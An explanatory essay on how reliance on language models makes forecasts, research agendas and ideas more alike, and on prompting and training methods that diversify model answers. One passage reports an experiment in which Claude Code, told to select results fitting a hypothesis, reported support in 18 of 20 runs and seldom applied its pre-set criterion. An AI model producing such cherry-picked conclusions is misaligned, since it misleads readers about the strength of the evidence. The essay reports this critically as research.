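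Kim and colleagues ran a simulation closer to present practice, in which language models ranked real CVs and each firm interviewed its top quarter. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates whom any competent recruiter would have rejected, so the gap between these figures overstates the effect of using similar models.

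The hiring result matters for advice about AI when people gain by choosing differently. For example, if two charities ask a model which AI safety project most deserves money, and the best project needs only one funder, the second charity may do better by forming its own opinion. Two ministries that ask how many data centres their country has lose nothing by getting the same correct answer.

### Why long-range questions about AI are hard to score

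A group can immediately measure how much the variance term in the crowd-error identity has fallen if its members record their estimates before and after asking a model. Calculating the other two terms requires knowing the true answer. For forecasts about the distant future of AI, a group can therefore see how much variety it has lost long before it can tell whether its accuracy has improved.

These questions resolve slowly, and many concern rare events, which Lee and colleagues point out provide little data for scoring forecasts. Asking many short-term questions about AI instead helps less than their number suggests, because the answers depend on each other. If progress is faster than expected, forecasts about test scores, investment and jobs may all be too low. Under the formula used for advisers, 50 AI questions whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with one another would give a group about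 as much information as two independent questions. Skill at forecasting the next quarter may also not carry over to questions about 2050.

Human opinion is a poor substitute for outcomes that aren't yet known. Grace and colleagues write that the AI researchers they surveyed have no known special skill at forecasting. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Some of the spread in estimates that a model removes may therefore be noise, which a group is better off without. The rest may come from knowledge that only a few people have, and we can't tell the two apart from the estimates alone.

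We would learn little about which forecasts of existential risk were better even if we waited for the outcome. If no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 10% scores almost as well as a forecast of 1%, with squared errors of 0.01 and 0.0001. There is only one such event to score, and we would need dozens of separate events of the same kind to tell the two forecasters apart.

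## The range of ideas in research and AI safety work

When people average their forecasts, their differences help because errors cancel. In research, differences matter because they determine which ideas anyone tries. A field can correctly agree on which approach is most likely to work and still do badly if everyone works on it.

### Why a field should hedge

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, tells a fable about chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build toy models. All the chemists agree that the photographs are more likely to work, so they all use them, and they still have not found the structure.

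In Kitcher's simplest version, the chance that a method succeeds when n people use it is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance that the method would work given unlimited effort and k is how quickly effort pays off. The first few people add a lot and later ones add little. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one of the two methods will succeed. With N chemists in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is

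n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 20 chemists, the photographs have a p of 60%, the toy models have a p of 30%, and k is 0.2. The formula then gives 11.7 as the best number of chemists to put on the photographs. With 12 chemists on photographs and 8 on toy models, the community has a 78.5% chance of finding the structure, compared with 59% if all 20 use photographs. Even if the toy models had only a 2% chance of ever working, one chemist should still try them, because a twentieth person on the photographs adds almost nothing to the chance of success.

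If each of the 20 asks a chatbot which method is more promising, they all get the correct answer and all end up working on photographs. That advice is good for anyone working alone but bad for the group. Better advice would take into account how many other people had already chosen each method, but a chatbot usually doesn't have that information.

Kitcher suggests that ambition can help. If whoever finds the structure wins a prize, a chemist may prefer the less promising method because fewer rivals are using it. With the numbers above, nobody gains by switching once 15 chemists use photographs and 5 use toy models, and the community's chance of success is then 76%. Ambition helps less when a method needs several people before it produces anything, because a chemist who switches alone gains nothing. For that case, Kitcher proposes a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once.

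In models where researchers compete for credit, they need to know a lot about each method's prospects and what their rivals are doing. Weisberg and Muldoon argue, in a project description called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that slightly weakening two key assumptions changes how such models behave, so the models can't show that competition for credit produces the best division of work. This criticism mostly concerns the use of competition to divide the work. The case for dividing it requires only diminishing returns from adding work to one method and some real chance that the favoured method is wrong.

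Kitcher also assumes that the chemists will recognize the right structure when someone finds it. This assumption matters more for AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers may not be able to tell whether a method for controlling a very capable AI system works until someone builds the system. A minority that is right may therefore have trouble convincing everyone else, which reduces the gain from hedging.

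### When sharing results makes a field settle too early

Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that researchers can sometimes be more reliable as a group when they know less about each other's results. In an example of his model, doctors choose between two drugs. They know that the old drug cures 50% of patients. The new drug cures 50.1%, but they know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.

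In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she thinks is better. She then updates her belief using her own results and those of the doctors she is in contact with, following Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Only patients on the new drug provide useful information, so if every doctor goes back to the old drug, they learn nothing more and never correct their mistake.

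Suppose three of ten doctors think the new drug is 52% likely to be better and the other seven use the old one. The table gives the three doctors' results and their beliefs afterwards.

| Doctor | Cured out of 1,000 | Belief if all three share results | Belief from her own results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 510 | 48% | 54% |
| B | 500 | 48% | 52% |
| C | 470 | 48% | 46% |

If the doctors share all their results, C's unlucky results lead all three to give up the better drug, and the research ends. Combined results this poor or worse would happen about one time in five. If each doctor instead hears only from two neighbours in a ring, and these three are not neighbours, A and B carry on. A's neighbours may also try the new drug after seeing her good results.

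*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with many other settings and found that the benefit of less sharing usually disappeared. With ten doctors and a new drug that cured 51% of patients, full sharing reduced the chance of reaching the right answer by less than two percentage points. At 52.5%, it made no difference. With 100 doctors and the original cure rates, full sharing led to the right answer 99.12% of the time and the ring 100% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for full sharing.

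Less sharing therefore helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, little data in each round and little difference between the options. AI safety may well be such a case, since it is a fairly small field and much of it concerns systems that don't exist yet. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that ignoring good data is an odd response to a shortage of data. Researchers could instead share everything and preserve variety by continuing to test both options, or by requiring more evidence before dropping one.

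Zollman (2025) agrees in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a recent survey of the field, that variety matters mainly for hard problems and slows consensus. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which groups searching for the best solution sometimes did better when their members had less information about each other. Historical cases are harder to find. Philosophers often cite an influential negative study that they say led doctors to drop the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, but the idea seems to have lost support before that study appeared.

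Zollman's survey also covers models in which people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts. The opinion of someone with many more contacts than everyone else gets too much weight, and two experiments confirmed that group estimates lean towards the first guesses of the best-connected people. A chatbot that a whole field consults is an extreme case. That can be an advantage, because the most accurate networks in these models give the most connections to the most reliable members. A chatbot may be reliable enough to justify this influence on established facts, but the case is much weaker on what a field should try next.

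### Ideas produced with AI help

In the best-known early experiment, from 2024, Doshi and Hauser asked people to write very short stories and gave some of them plot ideas from a language model. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative on average, but the stories were also more alike. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) attributes the similarity to the experiment's design, in which all the plot ideas came from the same prompt. Its follow-up experiment drew the ideas from a range of AI personas, and the paper argues that this can reduce the loss of variety. The criticism is fair, but most people don't set up a range of personas before asking for an idea, so the original design may be closer to ordinary use.

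Meincke and colleagues found a similar loss of variety in brainstorming with ChatGPT. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reanalysed data from four studies and found AI ideas less varied in all 32 comparisons. Many of these comparisons measure the same ideas in different ways, so they are not 32 independent results. The difference ranged from 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations, which suggests that its size depends heavily on the task and on how much of the work the AI does.

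The broadest evidence comes from *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis that pools 61 effects from 19 studies. It finds a small but consistent loss of variety that publication bias does not explain. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen piece of AI-assisted work would be more typical of its group than a randomly chosen unassisted piece about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

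An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), put the loss of variety at 0.863 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 73%. But it used only six measurements of variety, from 1,017 participants, and the interval ran from 0.4 to 1.3. The later estimate is more believable because it draws on many more results.

The average may still understate the effect on questions about AI policy. In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Dolan (2026) explains that when de Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the experiments by type of task, the loss was largest when people solved a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and smaller when they thought of unusual uses for a paperclip. Asking how governments should prepare for advanced AI is much more like the transport question than the paperclip task.

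De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small loss of variety in essays and artworks produced outside the laboratory, and signs that people's ideas remain more alike on later tasks done without AI. If the second finding holds, researchers could not restore the variety of their ideas just by stopping their use of chatbots. Both results rest on small groups of studies, and de Rooij and Biskjaer call the evidence on later tasks preliminary.

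The kind of model and the way people use it both affect how varied their ideas are. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), people wrote essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. InstructGPT made the essays more alike. GPT-3 contributed a similar amount of text but had no statistically significant effect, which doesn't rule out an effect. These results fit the evidence that tuning makes a model favour its most common answers. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people had more varied ideas when the model asked them questions than when it took the lead and produced ideas in one go.

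A small average effect can also hide the loss of unusual ideas, which is the loss that matters most in research. If one person in fifty would have had such an idea but works from a chatbot's list instead, the average similarity of the group's ideas barely changes. In Kitcher's example, that person could be the only chemist trying the toy models.

### Shared style and shared content

Texts can become more alike in style while their content stays varied. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured how much the complexity of writing varied from text to text each month. They used more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, this variation declined in all three collections.

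The timing alone is weak evidence, because many other things changed after November 2022 and the variation in computer science abstracts was already falling, though it then fell faster. Sourati and colleagues also found that the amount of AI-written text predicted later drops in variation for the Reddit stories and the abstracts, but not for the news articles. They suggest that editors and house style may have protected the news articles.

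In an experiment that supports the link, researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Rewriting reduced the variation in complexity by 21% to 50% across the datasets and models. The models seemed to preserve the content, since 87% of the rewritten texts had a similarity score above 0.95 with their originals.

Such scores can miss a reversed position, so the result is not strong evidence, but it is plausible. People who ask a model to polish a draft, unlike those who ask it for ideas, have already decided what to say. Two grant applications that sound exactly alike may therefore propose quite different research, and the stage at which the applicants used a model matters more than whether they used one.

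### Has AI narrowed what scientists study?

The most cited evidence on science as a whole is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. The researchers used a language model to identify papers that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But the papers that relied on AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the others.

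To measure the range of topics covered, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a vector and compared the spread of equal-sized batches of AI and non-AI papers. They also found that later papers citing the same AI work cited each other 22% less often. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes the result as "lonely crowds", in which many scientists work on the same popular topic without building on each other's work.

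Most of the period these data cover came before chatbots. The data run from 1980 to early 2025, and Hao and colleagues date the generative AI era from 2023. That era accounts for a larger share of the AI papers than of the years because the use of AI grew so quickly, but they still call their analysis of it preliminary. Much of the AI in the study consists of tools such as image classifiers, which don't give advice.

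Hao and colleagues favour the explanation that AI tools need data, so scientists who use them concentrate on questions with plenty of data. This is different from scientists thinking alike because they take advice from the same source. Language models could have a similar effect by making well-documented questions easier to work on, but this study doesn't test that.

The 4.63% difference is between AI papers and other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so it does not show that science as a whole has narrowed. Part of the difference could come from vocabulary, because two papers that both describe training a neural network will look somewhat alike even if one is about proteins and the other about rocks. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation. Their finding is consistent with AI narrowing research, but it provides little evidence about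 people who ask chatbots for ideas.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examines how the variety of research topics has changed since ChatGPT. Variety stayed almost flat in physics and mathematics. It declined in health and life sciences, much more steeply after 2022. In computer science it fell at a nearly constant rate, which the study attributes to the field concentrating on deep learning and generative AI.

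The computer science result is a reason for caution in explaining any fall in the variety of AI safety research. Safety researchers may be converging on language models because companies are building them. The fall in variety would look much the same if researchers were converging because they followed language models' suggestions about what to study.

The results are clearer when AI systems propose the research themselves. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas with five language models and five agent frameworks, programs that let a model carry out a task in several steps. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same area and stayed much closer to their starting papers than later human work did. They also fell in areas where past research had had less impact.

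Tang and Yang compared agents' raw ideas with finished papers, so some of the difference may come from the months of work and review behind the papers. They also found that the agents' ideas matched later human research less well. The ideas could have been poor, or they could have been ones people would not have thought of, though the second explanation seems less likely given how close the ideas stayed to existing work. The results apply more to handing idea generation over to an agent than to a researcher who asks for suggestions and rejects most of them.

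### Varied methods and one verdict

A different kind of experiment, reported in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that AI agents need not all analyse a problem in the same way. The agents studied whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already tackled with identical data. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code each did the task 20 times, from research design to written conclusion, with no memory of other runs.

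The table compares the agents with 20 randomly chosen human teams. Overlap is the number of methodological choices that two analyses share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so an overlap of 1 means the choices are identical.

| | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses run | 342 | 359 | 1,058 |
| Median overlap between two analyses | about 0.45 | 0.70 | about 0.45 |
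| Concluded that immigration reduces support | 11% | 15% | 10% |
| Same, after a leading instruction | not tested | 25% | 90% |

The 11% figure for human teams covers all the teams with a recorded verdict, not just the 20 in the sample. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' methodological diversity and that Claude Code exceeded it. That is right if diversity means the number of different analyses. But two Codex analyses typically shared far more choices than two human ones, and by that measure Claude Code was only about as varied as the human teams.

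Both agents also varied less than the human teams on some choices. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern European countries, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's. When the agents combined several survey questions into one scale, both got results that differed from the human ones in the same direction. But they also planned several checks that none of the human plans mentioned. For this task, the evidence suggests that people who use an agent don't all get the same analysis, but it doesn't show that 20 runs of an agent can replace 20 teams.

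The leading instruction was for the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but its verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 out of 20 runs to 18. In the ordinary runs, it quoted a rule fixed in advance for what would count as support in half of its conclusions, but it did so in only two under the leading instruction. Codex's verdicts in favour rose only from 3 to 5.

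The 90% figure comes from an explicit request to cherry-pick, so it doesn't measure what ordinary users get. When the researchers just told the agents that they were scientists who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws, the number of runs supporting the hypothesis rose only from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, and both increases could be due to chance. People who read only the conclusions are most at risk of being misled. If 20 research groups asked Claude Code to find support for the same fashionable idea, 18 might report finding it, using methods varied enough to make their agreement look independent.

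AI could also increase the number of studies without adding independent evidence. In a simulation in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), greater use of AI produces more studies, which reduces random error, but also makes them more similar, which increases shared error. Knowledge was greatest at an intermediate level of AI use. With full automation, the field scored 0.76 for closeness to the truth (where 1 is perfect), or 0.56 if AI also suppressed findings of no effect. The simulation assumes that AI makes errors more alike, so it isn't evidence that this happens, but it shows that if it does, publishing more papers may not compensate.

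### The argument about AI safety researchers

Some AI safety researchers worry that their own dependence on language models will narrow the field's work. Many of them now use Claude Code or Codex for experiments and a chatbot for advice on theory. They argue that models speed up the work they do well, so researchers who choose work that models do badly look slow by comparison, and the field gradually shifts toward what the models are good at. If the most important problems are elsewhere, the field moves away from them, and researchers all move in the same direction because they use the same few tools.

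A language model's answers may also favour one way of interpreting an experiment, and researchers who discuss their results with the model every day may come to treat that interpretation as the default. For example, its answers might assume the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models store concepts as directions in their internal activity, or the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different AI systems come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve. Such assumptions could influence which experiments people consider worth running.

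The first part of the argument is about the time and effort that research takes, and it doesn't require anyone to believe what a model says. A researcher could ignore every opinion a chatbot offers and still choose a project that an agent can finish in a week over one that would take a year by hand. This makes the argument more robust than most worries about narrowing. It also resembles Hao and colleagues' finding that scientists gather where data are plentiful.

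One researcher describes attending a day of grant writing on AI safety, where academics were supposed to come up with ideas together. The lead author instead opened with ten ideas from ChatGPT, and the group spent the day developing those. The researcher says the final document was almost the same as ChatGPT's first answer. By this account, the ideas were about six years out of date, centred on the United States although the project was European, and already taken up by other teams. The proposal won funding. The same researcher reports a sharp fall in original proposals and a growing number about transparency, accountability, fairness and accuracy.

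The story is believable, and it shows how one answer can replace a group discussion. But it is one person's memory of one day, and that person already opposed using AI for brainstorming. The lead author's decision to cancel the discussion also caused much of the harm, and a list from a senior professor could have had the same effect. The popular themes of transparency and accountability feature heavily in European AI law, so applicants may choose them because funders ask for them.

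A narrower field has other possible explanations. Growing AI companies hire safety researchers to work on current products, which draws researchers away from more speculative questions whether or not they use chatbots. Current language models are also much easier to experiment on than imagined future systems. Some of this convergence may be sensible, since researchers can now test ideas that they could once only debate.

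The main reply is that language models could widen research by making unfamiliar work easier. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) notes that they can help scientists with literature, terminology, code and methods from outside their field. A philosopher could use one to run an experiment on deception in AI systems, and an engineer could use one to work through the literature on treaties. The finding that scientists who adopt language models cite more varied work is consistent with this. In reply to the testimony about clichés, one reader asked whether the author's experience included heavy use of the strongest paid models. The question is reasonable, but a better model helps only if it gives different applicants different ideas.

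No one seems to have published data on whether AI safety proposals have become more alike. The closest evidence is on US federal research grants. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that projects with more language-model involvement tend to be less distinctive and closer to work that the same agency has recently funded. The links between language-model involvement and both funding success and the number of resulting papers differed between agencies. The finding on distinctiveness fits the testimony about clichés, but it is only an association. Applicants with conventional ideas may use chatbots more, and some of the similarity may come from chatbots polishing proposals in similar ways.

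### How to test it

Funders could test the claim about clichés with applications they already hold. They could remove the dates, have several experts record the main idea in each application, and then compare the years before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The experts would sort by idea because ordinary text-similarity scores would rise if applications were polished in the same way, even if their ideas were as varied as before. The funders would also need to account for changes in what they had asked for. A comparison with a field where applicants use chatbots less would help to separate the effect of chatbots from changes in which ideas were fashionable.

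An experiment would be more convincing. A funder could randomly assign applicants either to write down their own ideas before opening a chatbot or to start from a chatbot's list. Experts who don't know which group each proposal came from could then judge the proposals for overlap and originality. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.334 in the meta-analysis, the experiment would need about 140 proposals in each group, and probably more because each proposal's similarity score depends on the others. A single workshop would produce far too few proposals, but a large funder could collect enough over a few rounds.

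To test whether safety research drifts towards what models do well, researchers could list the main kinds of safety work before a new model comes out, such as running experiments on existing models, developing theory and analysing policy. After the release, they could measure how much time the model saves on each. If the model is causing a drift, the kinds of work with the largest savings should gain a larger share of new projects in the following year, mainly among heavy users. If light users shift their work just as much, hiring or fashion is a better explanation.

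The same evidence would help funders decide which research to protect. People who make the argument about drift want funders to set aside some money for research that language models do badly. Kitcher's formula gives a reason to do so even if those projects look less promising. It also gives a reason to fund several people at once where a line of work needs a critical mass, as his laboratory directors do.

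The claim about inherited assumptions is the easiest to check. Researchers could ask the leading models many times how likely the linear representation hypothesis is to be true, without hinting at an answer, and ask people in the field the same question. If the models agree with each other more than people do, the next step would be to follow individual researchers for a year or two and see whether those who talk to the models most move towards the models' answer. A single survey could not show whether the models changed anyone's mind, because researchers who already agree with a model may enjoy talking to it more.

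## Prompting and training methods that widen a model's answers

A researcher who suspects that a chatbot keeps suggesting the same assumptions can make it choose words more randomly, ask in a different way, or switch to a model whose developer trained it to vary its answers. All of these can produce more varied text, but for a question such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, they help only if they add reasons or scenarios that the user would otherwise have missed. Nobody learns anything if a model gives one user an estimate of 5% and another 50% for no reason.

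### Raising the temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a program then draws one. Temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. If p is a token's original probability and T is the temperature, the new probability is

q ∝ p^(1/T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, so it works against the sharpening that preference tuning can cause. In the earlier invented example, 10% of replies put existential risk at 50% before sharpening, and only 0.3% did afterward. If the four estimates in that example were the only possible tokens, a temperature of 4 would restore the original shares exactly.

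But a model chooses each token from tens of thousands, most of which would make no sense in that place. The table assumes that 10,000 nonsensical tokens share a total probability of 0.1%, and that the model picks its estimate in a single draw.

| Temperature | "10%" | "5%" | "20%" | "50%" | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 23% | 5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 52% | 24% | 8% | 1.3% | 14% |
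| 2 | 18% | 10% | 4% | 1.1% | 66% |

The answer of 50% becomes more common at first, then rarer as nonsense replaces sensible answers. Each nonsensical token is still very unlikely, but there are so many that their combined probability is large.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem across 14 models. Probability typically falls steeply over the first few tokens, then flattens into a long tail that mixes sensible and nonsensical tokens, so keeping out the nonsense also removes some sensible tokens. These losses multiply over a long answer. If keeping out nonsense removes 10% of the sensible continuations at each of 20 choices, only 0.9^20, or about 12%, of the sensible answers remain possible.

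Raising the temperature also tends to change a model's wording more than its positions. Suppose a model is about to name the main cause of an AI catastrophe, and gives "loss of control" a probability of 99% and "misuse" 1%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 increases the probability of "misuse" only to about 2%. Elsewhere in the sentence, several phrasings may be almost equally likely, so repeated answers usually name the same cause in different words.

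*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites research in which higher temperatures added more incoherence than novelty. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) found that answers stayed similar in meaning even at high temperatures, and that the fixed markers around each turn of a chat contribute to this similarity.

A more promising idea is to put the randomness into the plan. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a method in which the model drafts a plan at a temperature of 1.2 and then writes the answer from it at the normal temperature. The model could then write coherent answers about AI catastrophe that each focus on a different cause. The plans still come from the same model, though, so if nearly all of them focus on loss of control, the answers will too.

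### Why the failure of min-p proves little

Min-p sampling discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. It is meant to prevent high temperatures from producing nonsense. In the example above, at a temperature of 2, a fraction of one-tenth removes all the nonsense and raises the answer of 20% to about 14% of replies. It also removes the answer of 50%, which a fraction of one-twentieth would keep at about 3% of replies. The rule depends only on probabilities, so it treats a serious minority view and a typing error alike if both are equally rare.

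When Jiang and colleagues tried the sampling method min-p for *Artificial Hivemind*, 81% of the pairs of answers to the same question still had a similarity above 0.7. They concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method doesn't show whether prompts can work, and that min-p may not increase variety anyway. In an earlier reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's creators, a team led by Schaeffer found that the original evaluation left out a third of the scores, and that the full data showed no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality or variety.

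The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that better sampling would be enough. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tuned several sampling rules for the most variety that kept at least 80% of the text valid. Min-p scored 0.29 for variety in meaning, against 0.25 with no filter. A rule with information about which tokens were valid, but only for the first two tokens of each answer, scored 0.40. All these averages have wide margins. They suggest that the models contain sensible alternatives that the usual rules don't reach, but users have no such information about which alternatives are sensible.

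### Rewording the request

Prompts are easier to change, and anyone can do it. Schaeffer and colleagues compared a plain request for a metaphor with five rewordings fixed in advance, using 12 topics and 15 models. One rewording asked for a "creative" metaphor. Another told the model to work out what most language models would write and then do something different. The most effective rewording gave the model the role of a poet known for startling imagery.

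All five raised measured variety. One measure, effective rank, is roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers' vectors differ. The poet prompt raised it by 66% within a typical model, from 17.4 to 28.9, and by 175% when the researchers pooled all the models' answers, from 43.7 to 120.2. Longer answers can't explain this, because the poet prompt produced the shortest ones.

The gain in ideas was much smaller. When Claude sorted the answers by their core idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest prompts. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The share of answers that Claude couldn't classify roughly doubled, to around 40%, so some of the extra variety may just be answers that are hard to understand. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure whether the metaphors were any good.

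The same prompts would work poorly for forecasts. Someone who tells a model to avoid what other models say about existential risk will get a number other than 10%, but the instruction contains no information about whether the right number is higher or lower. The prompts are more useful for finding reasons. Asking for a cause of catastrophe that most models would leave out could bring up misuse or an accident, and the user could then judge whether the argument is sound. Kirsten and colleagues found that stronger prompting recovered some of the valid answers missing from models' default replies, but left a substantial gap.

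### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues' prompting method, verbalized sampling, asks the model to write out a range of answers instead of giving one. It works in three steps:

1. The user asks for, say, five answers to a question, each with its probability.
2. The model writes all five in one reply.
3. A program draws one of them, either according to the stated probabilities or with equal chances, or the user reads the whole list.

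The idea is that a tuned model asked for one joke about coffee will give a cliché, but a list of jokes with probabilities has to contain several. Having a program draw from the list also avoids a known weakness, stated in the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026). In one of that study's prompts, a model is told that it produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs.

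In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues found that the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as a direct request did. People also rated its answers as more varied. The table gives their average ratings of how different two answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | List of five | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
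| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain in variety comes from asking for a list, while for poems and stories, most of it comes from asking for probabilities. Asking for answers that each have a probability below 10% increases variety further. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones, and the smaller ones lost more quality under the basic version of the prompt.

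A plain request for every possible answer may work as well as verbalized sampling on factual questions. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two methods on simple questions with many right answers. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 93% of the valid ones with the plain request and 87% with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model covered 92% with the plain request and 94% with verbalized sampling. A user who wants a range of causes of AI catastrophe could therefore start by asking for all of them, without requesting probabilities.

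### A random number for each user

Whether the third step helps depends on who sees the list. Suppose a model is asked for the risk of an existential catastrophe and lists four answers, 10%, 5%, 20% and 50%, to which it assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If a program then draws one answer for each user, one ministry may get 5% and another 50% from the same model with the same information.

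The average of the four answers, weighted by their probabilities, is 14.5%, and a drawn answer typically differs from that by about 13 points. This random variation adds the same amount, on average, to the individual squared error and to the variance in the identity for a crowd's error, so the two additions cancel in a large crowd. The users disagree more, which would look like a healthy range of opinion in a survey, but the added disagreement comes only from random draws. Each user is less accurate, and their combined estimate is no better than if the model had given them all 14.5%.

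A user who reads the whole list with a reason for each answer can judge the answers better. For example, the answer of 50% might rest on a claim that nobody will learn to control systems more capable than people, and the user can examine that claim. But the model may have invented the reasons to fit the number, as Claude Opus seems to have done in 2024. The stated probabilities probably reflect how often people have written each figure, not how strong the case for it is.

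Random variation between users is more useful for choosing research projects than for estimating a risk, where it can do harm. It helps users divide up the work by sending a few of them to the less promising method, as in Kitcher's example of the chemists.

### Rewarding answers that are good and different

Developers can also train a model to give more varied answers. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. If the reward measures only quality, nothing in the training favours a second good answer once the model has found one.

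*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a training method that rewards answers for both quality and difference. The model writes eight answers to each prompt. A classifier trained on human judgements groups answers that mean the same thing, and each answer gets a difference score based on how many of the others mean something else. The answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by its difference score.

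Suppose six of eight answers about how governments should respond to advanced AI recommend licensing developers, one recommends funding safety research, and one is nonsense. The quality scores in this example are invented.

| Answer | Quality | Difference | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing (each of six) | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 1.09 |
| Safety research | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
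| Nonsense | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

Multiplying the two scores gives nonsense the lowest reward, whereas adding them would reward it slightly more than licensing. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding did about as well once they had put the scores on a common scale, so the choice matters less than the example suggests.

The original Llama model gave an average of 5.3 distinct answers per prompt on a test of novelty. Training for quality alone cut this to 2.1. Training with DARLING kept it at 5.5 and also scored higher for quality, with GPT-4o as the judge, so for this model DARLING mainly prevented a loss. With DARLING, a larger Llama model rose from 3.0 distinct answers to 4.3. When asked four times for one shop to buy a leather wallet from, the larger model named Amazon every time before DARLING, and Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice afterwards.

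The measure of difference has to capture meaning. When Li and colleagues instead rewarded unusual word sequences on maths problems, the model often earned the reward by switching languages or remarking on how hard the problem was. Even with a good measure, an official who asks a model trained this way about AI policy would get one recommendation, without knowing that a colleague got another. The quality score could also be lower for unusual positions if the raters behind it prefer familiar ones.

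### The strongest successor

The best-supported successor in 2026 seems to be MoDA, which *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces. It trains one model to answer under six numbered roles, using instructions as simple as "You are role 3". An answer earns a reward for difference only if its quality passes a threshold based on five of the original model's answers to the same prompt. Difference is the distance to the nearest of the other five roles' answers, so one outlier can't make the whole set look varied. A user who leaves out the role gets a single ordinary answer.

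The table compares versions of a small Qwen model that answers without reasoning first. Variety is the average distance between answers on four writing and science tasks. Accuracy is the average score on seven general tests, including MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects.

| Version | Variety | Accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 63% | 82% |
| DARLING, its own recipe | 0.23 | 63% | 55% |
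| DARLING, MoDA's training data | 0.31 | 58% | 63% |
| MoDA | 0.42 | 73% | 81% |

The MoDA paper trained its own DARLING versions, and methods often do worse when a competing team applies them. When the Qwen model reasoned before answering, MoDA's gain in accuracy shrank to one percentage point, and quality on one writing test fell from 4.9 to 3.4. MoDA also raised variety only from 0.16 to 0.18 when the task was to propose a future scientific paper from earlier work.

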